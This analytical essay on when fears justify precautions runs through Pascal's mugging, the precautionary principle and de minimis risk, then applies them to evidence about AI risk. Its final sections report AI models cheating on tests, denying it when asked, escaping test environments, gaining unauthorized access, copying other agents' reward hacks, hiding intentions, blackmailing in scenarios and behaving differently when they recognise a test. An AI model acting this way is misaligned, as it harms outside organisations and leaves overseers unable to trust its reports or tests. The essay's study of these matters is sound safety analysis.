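Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith adapts a case by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger demands Smith's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that kills billions of people if Smith refuses. Smith doesn't believe him. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths on average. Under expected utility theory, which ranks actions by the average value of their outcomes, Smith should therefore hand it over. Lowering the probability to one in a hundred billion doesn't necessarily change this, because the loss can grow too, once Smith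 counts the animals, the suffering of the survivors and all the people who would never be born.

Infinite losses make the problem worse. Some people think that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as the death of one innocent person, and the obvious way to express this in the theory is to treat the death as an infinite loss. But any chance of an infinite loss, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. As Smith points out, nobody could then justify driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive might kill someone.

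The payroll firm has some protection against arbitrary fears because the damage from a theft is limited. If the worst possible theft would cost the firm, its clients and their employees $50 million in total, the threshold for the barrier can't fall below 0.08 per cent. Anyone who wants a lower threshold has to explain how the theft of a payroll database could cause more than $50 million in damage. But this limit doesn't resolve the problem for very cheap precautions, or for catastrophes that start at the firm and spread.

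### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised this style of reasoning in *Worst-Case Thinking*, a 2010 essay on his blog, Schneier on Security. He describes it as imagining the worst possible outcome and "then acting as if it were a certainty". He objects that it considers what could go wrong but ignores the other costs and benefits, and that it requires anyone who favours an action to prove the worst outcome impossible. It can also support either side of any question, since a nuclear power station might melt down, but without one society might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. And it rewards ignorance, because the less people know about a danger, the more they can imagine.

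Schneier adds that worst-case thinking can be applied to "any fear that would make a good movie plot". The details that make a plot gripping also make it less probable. A gang is more likely to rob the payroll firm than to rob it after kidnapping an administrator's daughter, but people remember the second story.

The firm's engineers design the network as though an intruder were certain. They adopted that premise after comparing costs, and they have said what evidence would make them drop it, which distinguishes it from the arbitrary fear it may look like.

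Schneier concludes that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. That rule is a poor way to judge which fears are serious, because the status quo may be the dangerous option. One reader responded to the essay by citing the disaster then unfolding in the Gulf of Mexico, where an industry had dismissed a perhaps inevitable event as unthinkable.

### The precautionary principle and its remedy

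Governments face the same problem with chemicals and new technologies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved a causal connection, as with asbestos and lung disease. When proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. The precautionary principle is a response to that history. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is more demanding because it calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect.

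*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes three parts that the philosopher Neil Manson found in every version of the principle. The first describes the damage, the second sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and the third prescribes a remedy. For the payroll firm, the damage is a theft of bank details, the evidence is the record of thefts and flaws elsewhere, and the remedy is the barrier.

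Manson argues against what he calls the catastrophe principle, under which a remedy is required if the evidence shows that catastrophic damage is possible. He objects that the remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. The barrier could fail on payday and leave 60,000 people without wages, which could start a run on the banks and then a depression. This is absurdly unlikely but possible, so the principle both requires the barrier and forbids it. Turner and Hartzell compare this objection with a familiar reply to the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of fear.

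The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objects that a strong precautionary principle would prohibit both regulating and not regulating. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. That is a fair reply, but comparing the dangers requires evidence about both, so defenders who make it can no longer claim that possibility alone is enough to justify precaution.

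The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts a restriction of this kind. He starts from maximin, which, like minimax, picks the option with the best worst case. On its own this can be far too cautious. If one option pays 7 or 6 depending on how things turn out, and the other pays 15 or 5, maximin chooses the first, giving up a possible 8 to avoid losing 1. Gardiner would use the rule only under four conditions:

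1. The probabilities are unknown, or very insecure.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition rules out the payday depression. It is hard to reconcile with the first, because someone who knew nothing about an outcome's likelihood couldn't call it realistic. The two are consistent only if the first means that the probabilities are known only roughly, as with the engineers' range of 1 to 20 per cent for a break-in this year.

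"Realistic" also needs a definition. David Resnik, another philosopher who defends a precautionary principle, asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as a precedent, an analogy or a good fit with what people already know. He says a threat can be plausible in this sense even if we think it almost impossible. This standard helps when nobody can estimate a probability, but it counts some very remote dangers as realistic.

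### A minimum that the size of the loss can't lower

Most writers on the precautionary principle accept that a threat must have some minimum plausibility, backed by evidence, before precaution is due. They often call this the *de minimis* requirement, after a legal maxim that courts don't concern themselves with trifles. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, trace its use for risks to the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1980s. The agency argued that many substances can cause cancer in principle, but that some are so unlikely to do so in the amounts people use that it could ignore them. Carter and Peterson's examples of risks too small for precautions include a one-in-19-billion lifetime chance of cancer from certain food additives.

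The requirement has to come first. Defenders of precaution usually say that the worse the harm, the less evidence people need before acting, and without a minimum this leads straight back to the mugger. So a threat must first reach the minimum, whatever its size, and only then may the size of the harm reduce the evidence needed. If *t* is the minimum probability, a precaution is worth taking only when

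*p* > the larger of *t* and *c*/(*rL*).

Suppose the firm sets *t* at one in 100,000. This doesn't affect the barrier in the ordinary case, because its threshold of 0.8 per cent is already much higher. But for any loss above $4 billion, *c*/(*rL*) falls below *t*, and claiming a larger loss no longer helps, so the mugger and the claimant with the $5 trillion banking collapse both have to produce evidence.

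A minimum like this can rule out worthwhile precautions. Suppose good evidence showed a one-in-200,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, and a $20,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save $2.5 million on average, yet we would ignore the danger under this rule. A lower *t* would fix this case, but we would also have to act on more arbitrary threats like the mugger's. A higher *t* causes what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem: if the principle requires too much evidence, it no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it.

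Someone also has to decide how bad the harm is. Carter and Peterson mention a $15 million highway project in Texas that stopped for several weeks in 2012 because a spider thought to be extinct turned up on the site. Environmentalists and builders disagreed sharply about how much its extinction would matter. If one person's alarm is enough to lower the standard of evidence, the standard will nearly always be low, since almost any harm seems severe to somebody. An average of everyone's opinions may hardly change from one case to the next, because developers always play the harm down and regulators always play it up. The payroll firm can avoid some of this disagreement by adding up the actual losses to its clients and their employees, but it still has to decide how severe a harm identity theft is.

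### When the estimate itself is doubtful

A probability of one in a billion means little if it comes from a bad study. Carter and Peterson ask how people should combine a probability with the quality of the evidence behind it. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a substance will give someone cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying the two gives

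0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹.

The less anyone trusts the estimate, the safer the substance looks, which is plainly wrong.

Keeping the two numbers apart causes a different problem, because a small difference in confidence can then outweigh an enormous difference in probability. Suppose the firm ignores a risk only if the engineers estimate its probability at below one in a million and are at least 90 per cent sure of that estimate. It will ignore a risk of just under one in a million if they are 91 per cent sure, but not a risk of one in a trillion if they are 89 per cent sure.

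Defenders of the principle could answer by holding the feared outcome fixed. Doubt seems to call for more caution because things might turn out worse than estimated. But if the engineers have already picked the worst outcome they consider realistic, they have nothing worse to allow for. Weak evidence for that outcome is then a reason to take less precaution against it, so multiplication would adjust the level of precaution in the right direction.

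This works for alarming estimates but not for reassuring ones. In Carter and Peterson's example the outcome is already fixed, since it is cancer throughout, and doubt about the estimate still ought to worry people. What the multiplication leaves out is the chance of harm if the estimate is wrong. Let *s* be the probability that the estimate *p* is right, and let *p*′ be the chance of harm if it isn't. The overall probability is

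*sp* + (1 − *s*)*p*′.

If *p*′ is one in a thousand, the substance has a risk of 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.99 × 0.001, or about one in a thousand, which nobody should ignore. Suppose an anonymous letter says that a gang has an even chance of breaking into the payroll firm this year. If the engineers give the letter a 5 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise keep their usual 5 per cent for a break-in, they get 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 7 per cent. Doubt about either estimate moves the answer towards what the engineers would have thought without that estimate, so it raises the risk in the reassuring case and lowers it in the alarming one.

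The formula needs a value for *p*′, which may be as doubtful as *p* was. Carter and Peterson also point out that once people ask how reliable an estimate is, they can ask how reliable *that* judgement is, and so on. But a rough *p*′ is still better than the value of zero implicit in multiplication.

### Small risks that add up

A rule that ignores small risks can be flawed even with perfect estimates. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) considers rules that also accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, as most defenders of the principle do. He proves that two natural versions violate a condition that good rules for public policy should satisfy.

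The first version ignores small *differences* in catastrophic risk. Suppose the payroll firm has four barriers, which keep the yearly chance of a ruinous theft at 1 per cent. Removing one raises it to 1.4 per cent, removing two to 1.8, and removing three to 2.2. The firm lets large savings outweigh any difference under one percentage point, and each removal saves a lot of money. It therefore prefers three barriers to four, two to three, and one to two. But the difference between one barrier and four is 1.2 points, so under the same rule the firm prefers four to one, which makes its preferences circular.

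The second version ignores any catastrophic risk below a fixed *level*. This avoids the circle, but every part of a plan can pass under the rule while the whole plan fails. Stefánsson's example is a regulator who approves chemicals for farming. Each chemical may pass while the full set fails, even if the chemicals don't affect one another. To be safe, the regulator would have to judge all present and future submissions together. The same happens with the firm's 500 software components. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious flaw and so passes a limit of 0.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 39 per cent.

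Defenders of precaution can avoid the conflict by refusing all trade-offs, but then no benefit could justify any increase in catastrophic risk. They can also limit the principle to cases where nobody can compare likelihoods at all, which Stefánsson thinks almost never happen. Limiting it to cases where probabilities are very uncertain or people can't compare the values involved may not be enough, because Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that related conflicts remain in those cases. One of his results assumes a version of the principle in which two acts with the same chance of catastrophe are both acceptable, and he admits that a defender might reject that assumption.

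Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that a threshold for ignoring risks has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. They say it will either lead people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as the certain death of a person, or be too hard for ordinary people to use. If ten million people draw lots and the loser dies, each person's risk is one in ten million, so a rule that ignores any risk below one in a million ignores them all, even though someone is certain to die. A rule that first added up all related risks would avoid this mistake, but few people could do the calculation. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, report that Terje Aven and a colleague have defended the threshold as useful in practice.

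Smith keeps the idea of a negligible risk but defines it by abnormality instead of probability. On his view, a risk is small if it would be abnormal for the action to have that result. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but its winning wouldn't be abnormal, since some ticket has to. It would be abnormal for a stranger with the power to start a nuclear war to use it to steal wallets, because that would need a lot of explanation. This captures why the mugger's threat seems different from a long run of bad luck. The dispute is then about what counts as normal, and it isn't settled. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson and considers changing the theory.

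### Hansson's two tests

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to sort fears without assigning probabilities. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) is about nanotechnology, whose critics warned of tiny machines that could control people's minds and whose supporters promised machines that would cure cancer. Hansson calls both claims mere possibility arguments, because they draw a practical conclusion only from the fact that something could happen.

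Hansson thinks such arguments are sometimes reasonable. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though there is no reason to think it is. In terms of the threshold formula, he loses nothing by putting the pistol down, so any chance at all that it is loaded is enough. But people can invent such arguments without limit, since almost any action could lead to a quarrel that ends in a war.

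His test of *alternative effects* is to check whether the same act might have an opposite effect that is just as plausible and at least as important. Tiny devices that carry drugs around the body might be toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, so the mere possibility of poisoning is no reason to stop the research. If the two effects are equally important, the test only cancels the argument for stopping the research and doesn't show that it should go ahead.

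Hansson's test of *alternative causes* asks whether an equally serious harm would be just as plausible without the act. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. He replies that any useful new technology might do that, including whatever people would develop instead, so it isn't a reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular. The fear about the pistol passes both tests. Nothing comparably good could come of pulling the trigger, and the visitor is in no such danger if he puts the gun down.

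Under Hansson's tests, a fear seems arbitrary if someone can invent an opposite one that is just as convincing. For example, a second stranger might order a nuclear strike on anyone who gives in to muggers. This isn't a complete answer to Pascal's mugging, because the first stranger has actually made his threat, which might make it very slightly more likely than the invented one. When billions of lives are at stake, that difference could still decide an expected utility calculation. Hansson's tests avoid this by treating the two possibilities as equal when nobody can tell them apart, but that is another way of ignoring small differences.

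### Three fears at the payroll firm

Three engineers each bring a fear to the finance director. The first thinks the software employees use to log in from home has an unknown flaw, and objects to letting it connect directly to the payroll database. The second thinks every processor contains a backdoor, a hidden way in built by its manufacturer, and objects to buying more computers. The third thinks a software update could wreck the firm's systems, and objects to installing updates.

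| | Flaw in the remote-access software | Backdoor in every processor | Catastrophe from an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence for it? | Yes, many similar flaws | Very little | Yes, for serious faults |
| Is an opposite effect as plausible? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would equal harm be as plausible without the act? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a precaution worth its cost? | Yes, a barrier | None against this fear alone | Yes, a trial on a few machines |

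The fear about remote access passes every test. The engineer can't point to a specific flaw, but the record of old flaws and break-ins elsewhere makes one likely enough to plan for. A barrier between the software and the database might occasionally delay an urgent payment, which is much less serious than a theft. If a thief has a 3 per cent chance of getting in this way each year (an invented figure), a $20,000 barrier like the earlier one saves $75,000 a year on average.

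The verdict depends on the proposed action, though. The evidence supports adding a barrier behind the remote-access software. If the engineer had instead wanted to switch to another company's software, the fear would have failed the test of alternative causes, because the new program could just as easily have an unknown flaw.

The fear that every processor has a backdoor fails on almost every count. Spectre, an accidental weakness that let some processors leak secrets, is poor evidence of a conspiracy among all processor makers. Buying different computers wouldn't help, because the claim is about *every* processor. The firm could go back to paper, but then it would probably pay many of its clients' 60,000 employees late. The size of the feared loss doesn't support the engineer's case either. A backdoor in every computer in the world might cost trillions, which makes *L* enormous, but replacing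 one computer with another prevents none of that loss, so *r* is zero and the precaution is never worth its cost.

A narrower fear, about a backdoor in one manufacturer's processors, would be harder to dismiss. The firm could buy processors elsewhere, so the fear might pass the test of alternative causes, and the engineers would have to look at the evidence about that manufacturer.

The fear of updates is realistic. Updates sometimes break the machines that install them, and an attacker who got into a supplier's systems could send malicious code to all its customers. But most security updates remove flaws that thieves could use, so refusing them exposes the firm to a danger at least as plausible and serious. The argument against updates fails both of Hansson's tests. It still supports the smaller precaution of trying each update on a few machines for a day before installing it everywhere.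 If attackers are already using the flaw an update fixes, as they often are, the firm may have to skip the trial.

### Where the filters disagree

The danger from updates is plausible enough to deserve attention, so it meets the minimum plausibility requirement. Hansson's tests are for deciding whether a danger is a reason to avoid a particular act, and by those tests this one isn't a reason to avoid installing updates. A firm that used only the plausibility requirement might stop installing updates, while a firm that used only Hansson's tests might never think of trying them out first.

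The filters split differently on the processor fear. Resnik's version of plausibility might let it through, since engineers can explain how a backdoor would work and why a government would want one. Requiring a minimum probability would probably exclude it, if the estimate accounted for the difficulty of involving every manufacturer and keeping the secret. Smith's test would probably exclude it too, because a secret on that scale would require a lot of explanation.

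The firm can sometimes cover a fear that fails the filters at almost no extra cost. Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on Schneier's essay, pointed out that many improbable disasters have features in common with more probable ones, so it can make sense to guard against the whole class. If the firm buys an alarm for unexpected outgoing traffic because of ordinary thieves, the alarm may also notice a backdoor sending data out. (The alarm runs on a processor too, so the second engineer may not be reassured.)

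None of this produces an exact line between serious and arbitrary fears. In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) found it difficult to draw one in a principled way, and the later arguments give no reason to choose a cut-off of one in 100,000 over one in a million. Stefánsson's results also suggest that any fixed number will sometimes give strange answers. A cut-off is best seen as a way to save time, like a shop's rule that it won't investigate till errors under a dollar. The shop needs such a rule, but it should drop it if somebody is taking 99 cents a thousand times a day.

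The firm should apply the cut-off to the total chance of a theft from the payroll database in a year, by any route, rather than to each component separately. Otherwise an engineer who wanted to dismiss a danger could divide it into parts until each fell below the cut-off. The firm should also choose the number before it knows whose fear it is judging, and apply the same number to the dangers of the remedy. The fear about remote access would pass at any sensible cut-off. If a fear passes at one in a million but fails at one in 100,000, and the precaution would be expensive, the firm will usually learn more by looking for evidence about that danger than by arguing about the cut-off.

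## The evidence for treating an AI model as a possible opponent

A firm that can't tell whether a fear is serious will usually learn more by looking for evidence than by arguing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the best-known case for expecting an AI catastrophe is nearly all argument. Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky, who also wrote the dialogue on the security mindset, and his colleague Nate Soares. (Barnett and colleagues founded the AI company Mechanize. They open by remarking that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.)

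### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if companies keep training AI models roughly as they do now, the models will end up with preferences very unlike ours. They predict that once such models are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett and colleagues want a theory supported by evidence from systems people can study today. They say a theory that makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems" is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists, which they agree would be unreasonable.

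Barnett and colleagues also think the available evidence suggests that AI models aren't hostile. Millions of people use the models every day, often in situations that the training data never covered, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness shows little about its aims, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be hiding a plan to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, we should assume the cookies are safe.

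It is reasonable to trust a colleague's cookies because people have eaten their colleagues' baking for a very long time and almost none have died from it. The record for AI models that act on their own is only a few years long and is less reassuring.

The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues object that these behaviours are rare and are human failings, so they don't show that models have alien motives. Whether the motives are alien matters less than they suggest, because a developer deciding how far to trust a model mainly needs to know what it will do. A superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster too, as one commenter on a repost of their essay pointed out.

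### Is the demand one-sided?

Some defenders of the pessimistic view say that the demand for a test applies to both sides. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both expect models to become much more capable and to behave fairly well until they could win a conflict with people. Neither can then offer a test that would show, before that point, which of them is right.

The two positions are not quite symmetrical, though, because a single catastrophe would refute the claim that AI will never cause one, while no number of good years could refute the claim that it eventually will. Herley makes a similar argument about security, where a single theft refutes the claim that a system is secure. Good years can still count as evidence if the pessimist gives a yearly probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 10 per cent under one theory and 1 per cent under another, ten years without a catastrophe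 are about 2.6 times as likely under the second. Good years cannot test a theory that nothing will go wrong until models are strong enough to win, so its supporters need other evidence.

Defenders also say that people can sometimes predict how something will end without predicting the stages in between. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Critics answer that physicists know this because they have measured decay many times, and nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. They add that an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where to look for it next week. This objection seems right against people who are 90 per cent sure of catastrophe, but it has much less force against someone who says that the chance is at least 5 per cent and that nobody knows enough to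 rule it out.

Under Bayes's rule, if an observation would support a theory, failing to make that observation must count against it. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.20 in the pessimistic theory, and thinks researchers will catch models hiding their mistakes with probability 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. Catching them would raise the credence to about 0.33, and failing to catch them would lower it to 0.125. So a pessimist who cites misbehaving models as confirmation has made a testable prediction, and can't dismiss well-behaved models as irrelevant. An optimist who cites good behaviour also has to accept bad behaviour as evidence.

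### Weighing an argument without a decisive test

Another commenter on the repost objected to the demand for observations. The commenter argued that if a person can work out how a model might deceive its developers during training, a more capable model might too, even if no current model can. They wrote that "logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools". They also complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour was plausible.

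A reader who signs as S.K. made a related point in line-by-line comments on the essay. No present model could survive without people or seize power from them, so a model that wanted to do either would gain nothing by trying. If that's correct, the absence of attempts is very weak evidence about what models want, and it doesn't support the idea that they want power.

Arguments like these can make a danger plausible, but people can also go on producing them indefinitely. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to support them. They think that such futures can't be proved or disproved and that people can only judge how plausible they are. Their suggestion is to spend less attention on the worst imaginable consequence and more on the features of AI that it would depend on. (They searched for papers in September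 2024, so the review says nothing about more recent evidence.)

To be its developers' opponent in the full sense, a model would have to break their rules, deceive them about it, and do both to serve some lasting aim of its own. Researchers can look for each of these separately.

### Models sometimes break rules

There is now a lot of evidence of AI models breaking rules. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested on cybersecurity exercises cheated (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task or broke the rules of the test to reach its goal, for example by looking for a ready-made answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest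 rate, at 7.8 per cent (茄子 2026, *最新安全评估报告*).

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat. In this test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model works as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with software tools. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

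The cheating rates range from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts two of Anthropic's models at 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent. Differences this large mean that cheating can't simply be something every capable model does. Training must have a great deal to do with it, which supports Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can make models safer by finding and fixing problems.

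The exact percentages are less reliable. Gray Swan averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. Developers could guard against the first model's cheating fairly easily once they knew which scenario it was. Testers may also miss some cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that they usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants opportunities to cheat in the tasks, so that software can detect whether a model has taken one.

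Models have also broken rules outside their tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less serious than some earlier incidents.

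Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of the more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error left the exercises connected to the real internet. The models quite possibly didn't know that the systems they broke into were real.

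Claude Mythos 5's behavior in a test by AISI is harder to excuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The test ran without the safeguards that normally limit what Anthropic's released models will do in cybersecurity, so the rate for ordinary users should be lower.

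The rate outside AISI's exercises is probably much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of what Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs from the model). This is compatible with AISI's 7.8 per cent for the same model, because a run can contain many completions and AISI's exercises give a model unusual reasons to look for a way around the rules. At just under 0.01 per cent, a million completions would include nearly 100 such attempts.

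Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users about misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI model rated as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks went without incident, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

Innocent explanations, such as unclear instructions, mistakes, or faulty tests that a model couldn't pass honestly, account for some of these cases but not all of them. Different testers have found models from several companies breaking rules, sometimes on real systems. The claim that models sometimes break rules to finish a task is about as well supported as the claim that well-tested software contains old flaws.

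### One agent's cheating can spread

A firm might try to manage this by having several agents work together and check one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see each other's work. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, and Vaid registered the plans in advance.

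When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no teammates' work to look at, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those next to a cheat also cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

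Most agents copied a cheat even when it carried the label "rejected", and 34 per cent still cheated when an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. An agent that sees a cheat accepted might reasonably conclude that the rules allow it, but that can't fully explain these results. In some of the experiments, Vaid changed only the label, so the label must have caused the difference between those groups.

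These results are bad news for anyone who multiplies small probabilities. Suppose one agent does a job, another checks it, and each cheats 2 per cent of the time. If they cheat independently, both will do so on 0.04 per cent of jobs. If the checker follows the first agent's example 94 per cent of the time, the figure is about 1.9 per cent, and the checker has hardly helped. (Vaid's 94 per cent is for teammates doing the same work, and a checker with different instructions might do better.)

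### Models sometimes deceive

After AISI's exercises, the testers asked the models whether they had cheated, and according to Constantin most would not admit it. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't expose all of the cheating either. According to 茄子, AISI warned that cheating doesn't show a human-like intention to deceive.

That warning is fair, and it applies to the denials too. A model may give a false account of its work because it misjudged what counted as cheating, or because it learned in training to produce confident reports whatever happened. Either way, the person relying on the report is misled. The cause matters more for predicting what the model will do next, since a model that is merely careless about the truth won't try to keep its story consistent.

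Stronger evidence of concealment comes from a model that Anthropic trained as an experiment. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes the study, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers trained the model on real programming tasks used to develop Claude. It began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this. The study shows that ordinary-looking training can produce a deceptive model, but not how often this happens in released models.

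Anthropic had also reported that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* gives the company's later explanation that the models learned the behaviour from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic says that newer Claude models no longer do it. The behaviour is still blackmail whatever its cause, but if changes in training can remove it, the test is poor evidence that models have a deep and permanent drive to protect themselves.

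There is good evidence that developers can't rely on a model's own account of what it did, but weaker evidence that released models deceive people as part of a plan.

### Lasting aims are much harder to find

The standard for showing that an AI model is an opponent should be similar to the standard for showing that an accountant is secretly working for a rival firm. An accountant who forges a receipt to close the books on time has broken a rule and lied about it, but isn't working for a rival. To show that an accountant is, an investigator would want to see the same outside aim behind many separate acts, preferably including some that made the accountant's own job harder.

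Most of the incidents don't show a model acting as an opponent, because the model was trying to finish a task it was given. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to their test. That is alarming, but OpenAI had asked them to pass the test.

Anthropic has described behaviour that looks more like pursuing an independent aim, in which a model acts against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. In the case studies, models altered records and concealed a change to a program. These cases give developers examples of such behaviour to measure, but they are individual episodes, and a motive that appears in one task may not appear in the next.

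The experimental model in the 2025 study comes closest, because it seems to have treated getting reward as its goal, and that goal affected its behaviour well beyond the tasks on which it had learned to cheat. An Anthropic study from August 2026, which InternetUA mentions, also found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that people often infer from results like Gray Swan's that small offences are a warning of large ones. The two training studies and Vaid's 70 per cent lend this inference some support, but none shows how far the pattern extends, and a model might cheat on a small task precisely because little depends on it.

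On the other side, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". They were assessing the models of summer 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

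These searches are reassuring only to the extent that they can detect misbehavior. When Anthropic looked for cases of unauthorized access, it began with about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that its method had missed. The company next scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The larger search is much better evidence than the smaller one, and finding all four known cases again is a good sign. But breaking into another organization's computers leaves traces that a search can look for, such as outside addresses, whereas a model that quietly did slightly worse work on safety research might leave none.

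### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Many of these results come from tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. According to an Anthropic passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios, including one where it could frame someone for financial crimes. In all three basic scenarios, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results and wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of what the model would do in a real emergency.

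As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose developers start with a credence of 0.10 that a model is misaligned. Their test never flags an aligned model, and it catches a misaligned model 80 per cent of the time if the model doesn't recognize the test. A misaligned model that does recognize the test behaves well and passes.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognizes the test | Chance that it passes | Credence that the model is misaligned after a pass |
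|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

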